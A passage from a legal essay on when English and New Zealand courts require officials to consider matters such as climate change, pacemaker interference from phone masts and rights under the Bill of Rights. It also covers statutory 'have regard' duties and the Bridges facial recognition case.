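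Bell and Fisher's other main criticism is that the judgment does not require a minister to justify postponing uncertain questions. The Transport Secretary dealt with what was settled and left the rest for the consent stage. They think this fits badly with the Planning Act, which was meant to settle contentious questions before a developer spent large sums on an application. The uncertainty about non-carbon effects will probably remain at the consent stage, so somebody will still have to decide whether to approve a runway without knowing how much warming it will cause. They would have preferred the court to develop a more demanding interpretation of the duty to "have regard" to climate change under section 10, rather than simply apply general principles about weight and discretion.

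In the court's defence, the objectors did not ask for this. As Bell and Fisher acknowledge, the parties agreed that the general principles applied and argued about the facts. The minister could also support his decision to wait by pointing to the expert committee's advice and to a later stage at which he or his successor could refuse consent. These points explain the justices' decision, but they do not prove that section 10 demands so little, and a claimant could still argue for a stricter reading of another statute with similar words.

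### Irrationality and the intention of the Act

A more basic objection is that the justices changed Cooke J's test while appearing only to repeat it. They quoted his words about the intention of the Act, but two paragraphs later they equated "so obviously material" with irrationality. The two tests can give different results because a reasonable minister might leave out something that Parliament expected ministers to consider, as in the example of ministers who ignored the smelter's demand for electricity.

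The strongest reply is that such a case belongs in the mandatory group. A claimant who can show that the statute impliedly identifies the matter does not have to prove irrationality. The court still asks what Parliament intended, but at an earlier stage. The claimant has to prove irrationality only when the Act gives no clear indication either way. Even then, the judge has to consider the statute, because whether an omission is irrational depends on what the power is for.

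This reply is mostly persuasive, but it works only if judges are willing to find implied duties. A judge who reads Simon Brown LJ's word "clearly" strictly may find very few. It is especially hard to argue that an Act "clearly" identified a matter that Parliament could not have foreseen, even if Cooke J's exception would have covered it, so a claimant will probably have to prove irrationality. The objection therefore matters most for risks that emerged after the Act was passed.

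### The policy under review again

The Supreme Court's decision restored the policy's legal effect, but the runway remained unbuilt. In October 2025 the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, opened a review of the policy statement. She made consistency with the UK's climate obligations one of four tests for expansion, alongside economic growth, noise and air quality.

Section 10 applies to a review as it does to a new policy, so the minister must again have regard to the desirability of mitigating climate change. Under section 6 the minister must then amend the statement, withdraw it or leave it as it is. Since 2018, however, the Climate Change Act has been amended to require the UK to reach net zero by 2050, a target the government adopted after asking its expert committee how the country should contribute to the Paris goals. The Supreme Court upheld the 2018 policy partly because the government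 had not yet decided how to respond to Paris, and a minister can no longer give that reason for leaving net zero out.

Objectors may have more room to argue about the non-carbon effects of flying. The 2018 policy left these for later, and a minister who postponed them again would need to explain convincingly why they should still be dealt with at the consent stage.

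## A phone mast and pacemakers (Thomas v Cheltenham, 2025)

The Heathrow objectors could not prove that the Transport Secretary had wrongly thought the law barred him from considering the Paris Agreement. In Thomas v Cheltenham, a dispute about a phone mast, the judges found that an official had made that kind of mistake.

In spring 2023 CK Hutchison Networks, trading as the mobile operator Three, applied to Cheltenham Borough Council about a 15-metre 5G mast on a grass verge beside Lansdown Road. Lefroy Court, a residential building for people over 55, stood nearby. Steven Thomas, who brought the case, put the distance at about 50 metres, and the council put it at more than twice that (*Steven Thomas v Cheltenham Borough Council*, High Court, 2024). Thomas was one of 50 objectors. Another, a Lefroy Court resident with a pacemaker, wrote that strong electromagnetic fields "could seriously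 put my health at risk".

A national order of 2015 already grants planning permission for masts of this kind. The operator need only ask whether the council's approval is required for the mast's "siting and appearance". If it is, the council can impose conditions or refuse. The council could therefore consider whether the mast should stand further from Lefroy Court, but not whether Cheltenham needed 5G.

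Under paragraph 118 of national planning policy, councils also had to decide on planning grounds only, and were not to "set health safeguards different from the International Commission guidelines for public exposure". Three supplied a certificate that its equipment would comply with those guidelines. In his report, the planning officer "duly noted" the health objections, quoted paragraph 118 and called the certificate sufficient, but did not mention pacemakers. On 26 May 2023 the council followed his recommendation and decided that the mast did not need its prior approval.

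### What the certificate covered

The guidelines come from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent scientific body based in Germany. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Mobile phone base stations*, the limits aim to prevent radio waves from heating the body excessively. Exposure from masts is far below these limits in places the public can reach. A survey published in 2000 measured exposure at 118 locations around 17 base station sites and found that it averaged 50,000 times below the public limit.

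Radio waves might interfere with a pacemaker without heating its wearer, so a limit that prevents heating may not prevent interference. ICNIRP's *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020) acknowledges that radio waves can cause harm "by unintentionally interfering with active implantable medical devices", but places such matters outside its scope.

The council's barrister argued that the guidelines nevertheless covered implants implicitly. His argument had some basis, since the exclusion the judges quoted concerns exposure "managed by qualified medical practitioners", which hardly describes somebody living near a mast. But a later passage, which the Court of Appeal did not quote, settles the point by also excluding interference with electrical equipment generally, "not only implantable medical equipment". Three's certificate could therefore be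 accurate without covering the risk the resident had raised.

The officer might have had a good reason for leaving pacemakers to somebody else. UKHSA's *Electromagnetic fields* treats interference with implants as a matter for the rules on medical devices, which require manufacturers to reduce foreseeable risks of this kind. If he had reasoned that the medical devices regulator was better placed to deal with the problem, he would have been exercising his discretion, but he thought he had none.

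### An option mistaken for a ban

In the High Court, Judge Jarman found that the officer had made an error. The Court of Appeal defined that error more exactly in March 2025, in *Steven Thomas v Cheltenham Borough Council & Anor* (2025). Andrews LJ, who gave the main judgment, applied the three groups as the Supreme Court had set them out in the Heathrow case. The mast's effect on implants was a permissible consideration, but the officer disregarded it as if it were prohibited, because he believed that paragraph 118 and the certificate together prevented him from considering it.

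The council's explanation of what the officer had done changed as the case went on. It first said that he gave the pacemaker objection no weight, then little weight, and finally that he had considered it as part of health in general. If he had weighed the objection, the council would probably have had a complete defence, since *Tesco* allows a decision-maker to give a relevant matter little or no weight. But Andrews LJ found that he had never weighed it. She accepted that judges should read planning reports with "reasonable benevolence", but still could not read this one any other way.

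He had also misread the policy. Paragraph 118 stopped councils from imposing their own radiation limits on matters that ICNIRP's guidelines covered. As Judge Jarman pointed out, the guidelines set no limit for implants, so asking Three to move the mast further from Lefroy Court because of pacemakers would not have breached that paragraph.

Andrews LJ described the prohibited group as information that "a statute or policy" requires the decision-maker to disregard. Simon Brown LJ's original version in *Fewings* mentioned only statutes. The difference matters because a council can depart from national planning policy in exceptional circumstances, as Andrews LJ noted, but cannot depart from an Act. An official who thinks a policy forbids considering something should therefore check whether it really does and, if so, whether there is a case for departing from it.

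The 2015 order also required the council to take into account representations from neighbours it had notified, but this did not make every point in 50 letters a mandatory consideration. On Andrews LJ's approach, the officer should have noticed that the pacemaker objection differed from the general worries about radiation, and then decided whether it was relevant to where the mast should go, though he could lawfully have decided that it was not.

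### Why the winner appealed

Judge Jarman had refused to quash the council's decision, so in Andrews LJ's words Mr Thomas "won the battle, but lost the war". The council appealed. A successful party usually cannot do this, because appeals are against a court's order, not the judge's findings. The courts are also reluctant to hear an appeal that will change nothing for the parties. But Judge Jarman's order itself recorded that the council had erred by failing to consider the effect on people with implants, and the judge who gave permission to appeal thought the case raised an important point of principle.

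The council feared that others would read the judgment as meaning that implants were always obviously material. Judge Jarman had called them an important issue that the council should have "grappled" with. The property magazine Estates Gazette reported in *Council failed to consider objections made on health grounds* that failing to consider the effect on implants properly was an error, and a busy planning officer would probably have understood the ruling the same way. If that was the law, any council that approved a mast without considering pacemakers would have acted unlawfully. Peter Jackson LJ observed during the hearing that the duty would then apply even if nobody had objected, and would extend to a passing pedestrian with a pacemaker.

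The Court of Appeal thought the council's concern legitimate but its reading of the judgment too wide. Judge Jarman had found that the officer wrongly believed he had no choice. The judge had not found that implants were a material consideration even on the facts of this case, let alone in every application for a mast. The court dismissed the appeal on that basis, so the council formally lost but obtained the clarification it wanted.

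The Court of Appeal refused to let Mr Thomas challenge the denial of relief. On 30 July 2025 the UK Supreme Court refused him permission to appeal because he had raised no arguable point of law (*Permission to Appeal*, 2025), so the decision about the mast stood.

### The evidence that was missing

Judge Jarman had refused relief under section 31(2A), which bars it if the outcome would very likely have been much the same. Nobody had given the council medical evidence about how the mast might affect a pacemaker at that distance, or any evidence that the equipment would produce the "strong" fields the resident feared. ICLR's *Thomas v Cheltenham Borough Council* (2024), a law report of his judgment, adds that he relied on the low level of the emissions. An officer who knew that he could consider implants would very probably still not have considered them.

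Andrews LJ said that a judge should not reason in this way if the omitted matter was *obviously* material, because the judge would have to guess how much weight the decision-maker would have given it. The judge should send the decision back instead. She inferred that Judge Jarman must have regarded implants as an optional consideration, because he had not sent the decision back. This reading is generous, since he had said that the council should have grappled with them.

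Her general point is also open to question, because section 31(2A) makes no exception for obviously material matters and she did not need one to decide the appeal. If later courts follow her, claimants who prove that an official ignored an obviously material matter will usually get a fresh decision, but those who prove only that an official mistook a permissible matter for a prohibited one may, like Mr Thomas, get nothing.

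Peter Jackson LJ relied on a 2007 case, *Harris*, in which a judge had held that an inspector need not deal with "the merest assertion" of an indirect risk to health from interference with electrical equipment. He added that the council's duty might be different if the evidence was different. A cardiologist's report on the resident's own pacemaker, or a manufacturer's warning about transmitters at that range, would have been much harder for the council to disregard. Stronger evidence can therefore turn a permissible consideration into an obviously material one, even under the same statute and for the same type of project.

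Another officer could still make the Cheltenham mistake. According to ISPreview's *New National Planning Policy Framework Lends Support to Broadband and Mobile* (2026), the government's August 2026 policy keeps the ban on using different health standards. It also says that masts should not cause "significant and irremediable interference" with other electrical equipment, and asks applicants for evidence on this as well as on radiation. A pacemaker is electrical equipment in the ordinary sense, so an objector can now argue that the radiation certificate is not enough. The government may not have been thinking of implants, though, and the policy also tells councils not to require minimum distances between masts and other buildings.

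### A regulator and a contested treatment

The Cheltenham objectors had no expert on their side. Professional opinion was seriously divided, however, in *Susan Evans & Anor v Gender Plus Healthcare Limited & Ors* (2025), a Court of Appeal case about the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England. In January 2024 the Commission registered a private clinic, Gender Plus, to provide cross-sex hormones to 16- and 17-year-olds. These drugs make a patient's body more masculine or feminine, and some of the changes are irreversible. In December 2024, after a further assessment, the Commission rated the clinic "outstanding".

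Between the two decisions, Dr Hilary Cass, who had led an independent review for NHS England, reported that doctors should use "extreme caution" before giving these hormones to anyone under 18. Former nurse Susan Evans and an anonymous mother challenged both decisions. BBC News' *Former nurse loses legal challenge over private gender clinic* reports that the High Court judge, Eady J, found the regulator's steps "rationally focused". On 1 December 2025 Lewis LJ, who had decided the Chiswell Green case that summer, refused permission to appeal. A single judge's refusal carries less authority than a judgment on a full appeal, but Lewis LJ applied the same test and gave detailed reasons.

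The Commission had to register the clinic if it was satisfied that the clinic met the statutory requirements, including that it would treat patients safely. It did not have to decide whether teenagers should receive these hormones, since the law allowed the treatment. This limited which considerations the claimants could argue were obviously material.

They first relied on the opinions of the clinic's founder, Dr Aidan Kelly, who had criticised the Cass review in the press. They argued that a clinician with fixed views might make unsafe decisions, and could cite both the Cass report and an earlier High Court judgment in support. Lewis LJ replied that the interviews and articles came after the registration, so nobody could have considered them then. Some of them existed by the time of the assessment, but nobody had drawn them to the Commission's attention. Its inspectors had discussed the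 review's findings with Dr Kelly in person, and it was not irrational to do so without also searching the press.

The claimants also pointed to differences between the clinic and the NHS. For example, they said that an unregulated company run by Dr Kelly referred patients to the clinic, and that patients could reach it without seeing a medical doctor. Lewis LJ found that the Commission knew of these differences. The clinic could not copy the NHS's arrangements exactly, so the inspectors had asked whether it achieved the same aims by other means. They had observed three consultations, attended a meeting at which clinicians decided on treatment, and spoken to 21 patients and their families. The inspectors did not have to investigate every detail of how the NHS's own teams now worked.

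A regulator therefore has considerable freedom in choosing which professional opinions to seek and how much to rely on them. But *Evans* gives little support to a regulator that avoids the main opposing evidence. The lead inspector had read the final Cass report before the assessment, and had watched how the clinic explained risks to patients partly because the report had raised the point. Lewis LJ did not have to decide whether the inspector could have left the report unread, and it is hard to see how she could rationally have done so.

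The claimants came closest to the Cheltenham argument when they said that the Commission's own evidence showed it had regarded Dr Kelly's opinions as irrelevant. Lewis LJ did not read the evidence as ruling out personal views in every case. The Commission's inspectors had used their discretion, and he had no reason to interfere. The government had a separate decision to make about private prescribing. Solicitor News' *Judicial review refused over government delay on cross-sex hormone restrictions* (2026) reports that the High Court refused to let campaigners challenge the government's delay.

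If the inspectors had put the Cass report aside because they thought the treatment's legality prevented the Commission from considering its risks, they would have made the same error as the planning officer in Cheltenham. The Commission had the power under the Act to attach conditions to the clinic's registration, and had already used it to exclude patients under 16.

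## Climate change and fluoridated water in New Zealand's courts

The English judges in the pacemaker and gender clinic cases applied the Heathrow test of irrationality. New Zealand judges still apply Cooke J's words in *CREEDNZ* about the intention of the Act. Since 2017 claimants have relied on those words to argue that ministers and officials had to consider climate change, and that a health official had to consider the right to refuse medical treatment.

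### A new report from the UN climate panel

In *Thomson v Minister for Climate Change Issues* (2017), a law student, Sarah Thomson, went to the High Court of New Zealand to challenge the government's response to climate change, which she thought inadequate and harmful to future generations. Section 224 of the Climate Change Response Act 2002 required the minister to set a national target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and allowed changes to it at any time. Section 225 provided for a review after each assessment report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate science. The IPCC began to publish its fifth report in 2013, but the minister, Tim Groser, did not review New Zealand's target for 2050.

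According to InforMEA's *Sarah Thomson vs. The Minister for Climate Change Issues* (2017), Thomson relied on section 225 and also argued, on ordinary public law grounds, that the minister should have used his power under section 224. The Climate Litigation Database reports that Mallon J accepted that the minister had a discretion, but held that the Act's purpose and the new report's evidence limited it, and that the minister had therefore acted unlawfully by not reviewing the target. This reasoning is close to Mason J's on updated information in *Peko-Wallsend*. Thomson had an easier task than most claimants, because the Act was about climate change and referred to the IPCC's reports by name.

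Mallon J nevertheless made no order. A general election between the hearing in June 2017 and the judgment that November had removed the government whose target Thomson was challenging. Members of the new government had campaigned for zero emissions by 2050. Scoop's *New Zealand student welcome’s decision in landmark climate lawsuit* reports that the judge saw no need to order a review because the new minister, James Shaw, had indicated that he would set a new target.

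Thomson also attacked the government's 2030 target as "unreasonable and irrational". The NZ Herald gives the target as 30 per cent below 2005 levels, or 11 per cent below 1990 levels. According to the headnote in New Zealand Law Reports' *Thomson v Minister for Climate Change Issues* (2018), one issue was whether the government had to consider the needs of Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of low-lying Pacific atolls. This part of the claim failed. RNZ's *Law student loses case against govt's climate policy* reports that Mallon J said the new government should weigh the competing factors and decide on the right targets. A court could therefore require a minister to reconsider a target when the science changed, but the minister still chose the figure.

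### Oil permits under an Act that is silent about the climate

The Crown Minerals Act 1991 does not mention climate change. It makes the Crown (the state) the owner of all petroleum in the ground and lets ministers grant companies the right to look for and extract it. When this dispute arose, the Act's stated purpose was to promote the search for and extraction of the Crown's minerals "for the benefit of New Zealand".

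In 2018 Parliament banned new offshore exploration permits and limited new onshore ones to Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island. The government then offered blocks of land there for tender, and in June 2021 an official acting for the minister granted two companies, Greymouth and Riverside, exclusive rights to explore for ten years. Law students from Victoria University of Wellington challenged the permits as Students for Climate Solutions, later renamed Climate Clinic Aotearoa. Across three courts, judges between them put climate change in all three of Simon Brown LJ's groups from *Fewings*. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Climate Clinic Aotearoa Inc v Minister of Energy and Resources* (2025) describes the reasoning at each level.

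In the High Court in 2022, Justice Francis Cooke, the son of the judge who wrote the *CREEDNZ* passage, held that climate change was a prohibited consideration. An official who gave it real weight when granting a permit in Taranaki would therefore have acted unlawfully. Cooke accepted that climate issues might be the most significant of our time. But he interpreted the Act's purpose as promoting mining, and read "for the benefit of New Zealand" as merely explaining why Parliament wanted to promote it. The Act had careful rules on matters such as good industry practice but none for weighing emissions. Parliament had also addressed climate change in 2018 by closing most of the country to new permits.

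The Court of Appeal dismissed the students' appeal in May 2024. French and Gilbert JJ agreed that the phrase about benefit recorded Parliament's belief that mining was beneficial, and did not set a condition for each permit. They held that climate change was not a mandatory consideration and expressed no view on whether it was a permissible one. Mallon J, who had decided *Thomson*, thought it was permissible. She agreed to dismiss the appeal because the official had considered the 2050 target.

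### Why the Supreme Court made climate change mandatory

In December 2025 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a minister must consider climate change when deciding whether to offer petroleum blocks for tender. Chief Justice Winkelmann, who gave the judgment, focused on the earlier decision to invite bids rather than the permits the students had challenged. She reasoned that inviting bids and then refusing every permit, for reasons already known at the start, would discourage the investors the Act was meant to attract. The minister therefore had to consider broad questions such as climate change before inviting bids.

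She found both readings of the disputed phrase grammatically possible, but the government's would have made the words "for the benefit of New Zealand" redundant, since Parliament presumably thinks that all its Acts benefit the country. The government's reading would also have forced ministers to make almost every deposit available. The court thought Parliament would surely have wanted to let a minister hold back an area if, for example, exploration there might provoke punitive tariffs. It concluded that the Act promotes mining that benefits New Zealand, so the minister has to decide whether an offer would do so.

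The government had some good evidence for its position. A review group had warned in 1991 against making one minister both a regulator for the community and an agent for the Crown's commercial interests. Parliament had therefore put environmental regulation in other Acts, and ministers repeated the point when they added the purpose clause in 2013. The court accepted that the Act had a "powerful promotional intent" and that the minister need not repeat other regulators' work. But this did not justify leaving out a large matter that no other regulator fully covered.

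The court gave four reasons why climate change was such a matter:

- Extracting and burning petroleum contributes heavily to greenhouse gas emissions.
- The effects of climate change are of pressing concern to New Zealand.
- New Zealand has binding international commitments to cut its emissions drastically.
- When officials made these decisions, no other regime dealt comprehensively with the climate effects of continued exploration.

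The government also argued that the effects were too theoretical to consider, because nobody knew whether the companies would find petroleum or how much. The court replied that finding and extracting petroleum was the purpose of the process, and that extraction would be profitable only on a large scale. The government could therefore consider the consequences before anybody drilled a well.

The judges quoted Cooke J's exception in its original form, along with a less familiar sentence from *CREEDNZ* in which he said that courts should be readier to infer a duty "the more general and the more obviously important the consideration". Unlike the UK Supreme Court when it considered the Paris Agreement, they did not ask whether leaving climate change out was irrational. The students would have had difficulty with that test, because three experienced judges in the courts below had read the Act as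 not requiring an official to consider the climate, and it is hard to call an official irrational for reading it the same way. An English claimant could try to avoid this problem by arguing that the words "for the benefit of New Zealand" impliedly identify climate change, but under Simon Brown LJ's formula the words would have to do so clearly.

### Why the students still lost

The students had challenged the grant of the permits, not the earlier offer, so the official who made the offer had given no evidence. The court also found that the official who granted the permits had considered climate change. That official had adopted the analysis in briefings that described the 2050 target and the advice of the Climate Change Commission, an independent body, that New Zealand should phase out fossil fuels in a managed way. The court required officials to engage with a mandatory consideration "with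 due awareness of its content and with a genuinely open mind", and held that this was enough. The official could then decide how much weight to give it, as long as the decision was not unreasonable.

This finding was generous. The geologist who advised the official gave evidence that nobody put the general impact of petroleum extraction on climate change before the official, because they thought it irrelevant. The government had also accepted that the official did not consider the wider climate implications. The court relied on the briefings' discussion of the transition away from fossil fuels, which concerns the wider problem but only indirectly addresses what another oil well would do to the climate.

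The students also relied on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. Section 4 of the Crown Minerals Act expressly requires decision-makers to have regard to the Treaty's principles. Officials had consulted only the iwi and hapū (tribes and subtribes) directly affected by the proposed permits. When one Taranaki trust objected that continued oil exploration was incompatible with a low-emissions economy, officials advised the minister that its objection did not fit the Act. The Supreme Court held that the Treaty required the Crown to gather information about how climate change affected Māori more widely, and to consider it before offering the blocks. But nobody had challenged the decision to offer the blocks, and the court doubted that the omission had changed it, because the government had just stopped exploration everywhere else and wanted a gradual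 transition in Taranaki.

Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Supreme Court* describes the judgment as an important precedent despite the dismissal. The judges did not strictly need to address the offer stage to dismiss the appeal, and a future minister could argue that this part of the judgment is not binding. But five judges agreed on it after full argument about how the Act works, so a lower court is unlikely to ignore it.

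### Section 5ZN and "if they think fit"

In 2019, Parliament amended the Climate Change Response Act to set a net-zero target for 2050, create the Climate Change Commission and add section 5ZN. The section allows anyone exercising a public function to take into account the 2050 target, an emissions budget or an emissions reduction plan "if they think fit". Its heading describes the target and budgets as "permissive considerations". The section helps officials working under Acts that don't mention the climate, because it makes it harder to argue that they must ignore the target.

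Justice Francis Cooke thought that "if they think fit" also meant that these matters could never be mandatory, which is the natural reading of the section on its own. But in the Supreme Court the government conceded that they could sometimes be mandatory, and the judges agreed in a few sentences. They held that the 2050 target, the only one of the three items in force at the time, was an aspect of climate change that the minister had to consider.

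The best defence of this ruling is that section 5ZN gives a general permission and does not cancel a duty that arises under another Act. Here the duty came from the Crown Minerals Act's reference to the benefit of New Zealand. A claimant relying on an Act without similar words would have a weaker case, because the government could argue that Parliament considered the matter in 2019 and left the choice to the official.

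### What Parliament has changed

In August 2025, before the Supreme Court gave judgment, Parliament repealed the 2018 restrictions on new permits. It also restored the word "promote" to the Crown Minerals Act's purpose, which had read "manage" since 2023. The court interpreted the older wording, so its reading fits the current Act. But the court doubted that the failure to consider Māori interests mattered, partly because the government had just ended exploration elsewhere. After the repeal, a minister who offered offshore blocks could not rely on that reason.

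A minister could, however, argue that the court's fourth reason no longer applies, since New Zealand now has emissions budgets as well as a target. This would be a partial answer at best because, as officials noted in 2021, the 2050 target covers only domestic emissions, while people overseas also process or burn petroleum from New Zealand's wells.

Recent changes have left section 5ZN in place but weakened the target it refers to. The *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* reduced the required cut in methane from living sources, such as cattle, from 24–47 per cent below 2017 levels to 14–24 per cent. It came into force two days before the Supreme Court's judgment. The *Climate Change Response Amendment Bill*, published in 2026, would also leave section 5ZN unchanged as introduced, but it proposed removing the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C from the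 purposes of emissions budgets. The minister therefore still has a duty to consider the target, but Parliament can decide how demanding that target is.

On 18 August 2026, Parliament also voted by 67 to 53 to block private climate claims (CNA, *New Zealand blocks lawsuits against firms over climate harm*, 2026). Bookman (2026), in *New Zealand's Shameful Climate Tort Law*, describes the Act as the first national law to rule out civil liability comprehensively for activities that cause harm by contributing to climate change. Its immediate target was a claim against six large businesses. The minister of justice said that it would not alter the government's own responsibilities (New Zealand Government, *Government clarifies climate change tort law*, 2026). Judicial review of ministers is therefore still available, and has probably become more important to climate campaigners.

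### Fluoride and the right to refuse treatment

In July 2022 New Zealand's Director-General of Health ordered 14 local councils to add fluoride, which reduces tooth decay, to their drinking water. The Health Act required him to consider the scientific evidence that fluoride works, and whether its benefits outweighed the financial cost, given the state of local people's teeth and the number who would drink the water. His detailed letter to each council covered these points but did not mention the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990, which protects the right to refuse medical treatment. The Supreme Court had held in 2018 that fluoridation counts as medical treatment under that Act.

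New Health New Zealand, a group that campaigns against fluoridation, argued that the omission was itself unlawful, and in November 2023 Radich J agreed. He held that an official whose decision might limit a protected right must consider whether the limit is justified, and that the decision is otherwise unlawful. He accepted that the amount of thought required would vary. He said that a librarian who asks somebody in an offensive T-shirt to leave, for example, need not write a legal analysis, but should think about freedom of expression and explain why the T-shirt went too far.

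Radich J left the directions in force but told the Director-General to reconsider them, and the Director-General confirmed them all in December 2024. By then the dispute had no practical effect on the 14 councils, but the government pursued its appeal because of what the ruling might mean for every other official. A Full Court of five Court of Appeal judges heard the case in June 2025 and allowed the appeal by four to one a year later, in *Director-General of Health v New Health New Zealand Incorporated* (2026).

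### The result or the reasoning

French P, the court's president, held for the majority that the Bill of Rights limits what an official may decide, and that a court must judge for itself whether the resulting limit on a right is reasonable. If the limit is reasonable, the decision is lawful even if the official never thought about the right, and careful reasoning can't make an unreasonable limit lawful. She relied on similar English decisions, including one about a Belfast sex shop in which Lord Hoffmann said that if the council's refusal had not infringed a right, "it would not matter if the councillors had never heard of article 10", which protects freedom of expression.

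She also thought that New Health had misunderstood mandatory considerations, which depend on the terms of the power an official is using. A duty that applied to every official exercising any power would be a different kind of duty. Parliament had written a duty to consider the Bill of Rights into some Acts, such as the COVID-19 Public Health Response Act 2020, and would have had no reason to do so if the duty already applied to every power. The Bill of Rights is therefore not generally a mandatory consideration unless the Act granting the power expressly makes it one.

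The majority's practical objection was that the Bill of Rights contains more than 20 rights, and that even judges disagree about when a decision affects them. One judge thought that a prisoner's hairpiece engaged freedom of expression, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Council staff and librarians were unlikely to do better. The practical burden was also evident in the fluoridation case itself, where the Director-General's reconsideration took almost a year to reach the same answer. Thirteen of the 14 councils contacted him with concerns about the ruling, and several asked for more time to comply.

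Mallon J dissented. She thought a limit on a protected right was "so obviously material" in Cooke J's sense that an official had to consider it unless the statute clearly provided otherwise, and she cited the Supreme Court's climate ruling as a recent endorsement of his test. Only a tiny fraction of decisions that affect rights reach a judge, so a rule that operates only in court does little for most people. If an official forgot the right but the decision was plainly justified, a court could refuse a remedy. She accepted that considering the right would probably have added nothing to the 2022 directions, but it would remind the Director-General to look again if the science or the state of people's teeth changed.

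The majority's argument from practicality was stronger than its argument from precedent. In a 2024 case about a cancelled passport, the Supreme Court said that decision-makers "must" consider whether a limit on rights is reasonable. French P had to read this as "should". Her reading has some support, because the same judgment said that failing to do so would not invalidate a decision if the limit was justified, but the Supreme Court may still adopt Mallon J's view.

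### Three subjects that often become mandatory

Crown Law's *What is relevant or irrelevant to the decision?*, a guide by the government's lawyers, names three subjects that typically become mandatory by implication: the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, New Zealand's international obligations, and human rights. Its example for human rights is a 2015 case in which a prisoner successfully challenged a refusal to let the media interview him. In the fluoridation case the majority gave that decision little weight, because the official had already treated freedom of expression as something he had to consider, so nobody had argued the point. The guide's advice on human rights is therefore now too broad as a statement of law, but it remains sensible, since a court will view an official more favourably if he or she has weighed the right.

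The other two subjects are not automatically mandatory considerations either. In 2012, when Greenpeace challenged another petroleum permit, the High Court held that the minister did not have to consider environmental matters arising from international obligations, so long as he had noted that other officials were responsible for them. Courts do not need to imply the Treaty of Waitangi as a consideration under the Crown Minerals Act, because section 4 names it.

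All three subjects are commitments the state has made to Māori, to other countries or to everyone under its power, and an official who ignores one may be breaking the state's promise. They apply across government, so an official can't easily say that they belong to another department. They also give a judge a reason to call a matter important that doesn't depend on the judge's own opinion.

A physical risk is different because it exists whether or not anyone has promised to do something about it. A flood, an epidemic or a warming atmosphere may do enormous damage even if the state owes nobody a specific duty to prevent it. The climate ruling involved physical facts (the emissions from petroleum and the harm from warming), international commitments, and a gap in the law left by the lack of another regime. The Supreme Court did not say whether the physical facts would have been enough without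 the commitments.

There is a good argument that they would. The minister had to decide whether an offer of petroleum blocks would benefit New Zealand, and it is hard to decide that while ignoring serious harm to the country. On this view, the treaties only confirmed what the science had already shown. Cooke J's sentence about general and obviously important matters also contains nothing about promises. The opposing argument is that the treaties, and the laws Parliament passed to carry them out, did much to make the importance of climate change obvious. The court could call the threat indisputable and cite the IPCC. Judges would have much less to rely on if asked to take the same step with a risk that experts disagree about and on which the state has signed nothing.

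The fluoridation ruling leaves open whether officials must consider physical risks, because its main reason does not apply to them. A court can protect the right to refuse treatment by examining the result of a decision, even if the Director-General never considered the right. No equivalent rule allows a judge to strike down an oil permit because it would cause too much warming. If the minister does not have to consider the warming, a claimant can argue little except that the permit was irrational. The majority's worry about overburdening officials is also weaker here. A duty to consider 20 rights would apply even to a librarian having an awkward conversation, whereas few officials ever decide whether to open a region to oil exploration.

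## Duties to consider that are written into legislation

The New Zealand students needed five judges to interpret the words "for the benefit of New Zealand" as including climate change. Parliament can make that argument unnecessary by naming the matter in the Act. A claimant then doesn't have to prove that every reasonable minister would have considered it, and a minister cannot justify ignoring it by saying it seemed unimportant. The court still has to decide how much consideration the Act required, which depends partly on its wording.

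### Three phrases and how much they require

Section 10(3) of the Planning Act 2008, the climate duty from the Heathrow case, is one of the most plainly worded. It requires ministers to "have regard to the desirability of" mitigating and adapting to climate change. They must give the subject genuine thought, but may then decide that other things matter more. The word "desirability" means that Parliament has already decided mitigation is a good thing, so a minister could not reason that it was undesirable. But the section does not say how much mitigation is desirable or by when, so the objectors to the third runway lost even though the Act named the consideration they relied on.

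The order behind the Cheltenham phone mast used "take into account" for neighbours' letters, and in English law that phrase means much the same as "have regard to". Some New Zealand judges have thought it stronger, reasoning that a matter taken into account must have some effect on the decision, whereas an official can have regard to something and then put it aside. That distinction is hard to defend in England after *Tesco*, because a decision-maker may give a relevant matter no weight at all. Parliament can strengthen either phrase by requiring ministers to explain how they considered the matter, as it did for the government's climate policy in the Planning Act.

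A duty to "have due regard to" something is more demanding than a duty to "have regard to" it. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities, whenever they exercise their functions, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups. In *Baker* (2008), a planning case about Travellers' caravans under an earlier version of this duty, Dyson LJ said that "due" regard is the regard appropriate in all the circumstances. A decision that could seriously hurt many people therefore needs more careful thought than a trivial one. A court can also examine whether the authority thought about the matter carefully enough, not just whether it considered it.

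None of the three phrases specifies how much weight the official must give the matter, but Parliament can specify that too. Planning authorities must have "special regard" to the desirability of preserving listed buildings and their settings. In a 2014 case about wind turbines near an unfinished Elizabethan lodge in Northamptonshire, the Court of Appeal held that this duty requires them to give preservation considerable importance and weight.

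### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The Court of Appeal applied the equality duty to an AI system in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force had been using live facial recognition in Cardiff since 2017. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, software compared them with a watchlist, and an officer checked each match before police stopped anyone. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed the cameras had scanned him, argued among other things that the force had not properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities.

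In the force's favour, nobody had produced clear evidence that the software was biased, and the supplier would not reveal details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The court accepted that the supplier might have good commercial reasons, but held that its secrecy did not discharge the force's own duty. The force had never tested the software for bias or asked anyone independent to do so. Having an officer check each match was not a substitute for testing, partly because people also make mistakes about faces.

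The equality duty can require an authority to gather information. The authority must also consider equality with an open mind before it decides. Under principles McCombe LJ collected in *Bracking* (2013), a minister cannot rely on knowledge that only officials had. The Heathrow justices were less strict on this point and treated what the Transport Secretary's officials had considered as his own thinking.

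The court in Bridges usefully required the police to find out whether their facial recognition software was fair, but they could still decide to use it. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published tests showing that, at suitable settings, the software's accuracy did not differ significantly by race or sex, and the force went on using it.

### The data centre at Iver

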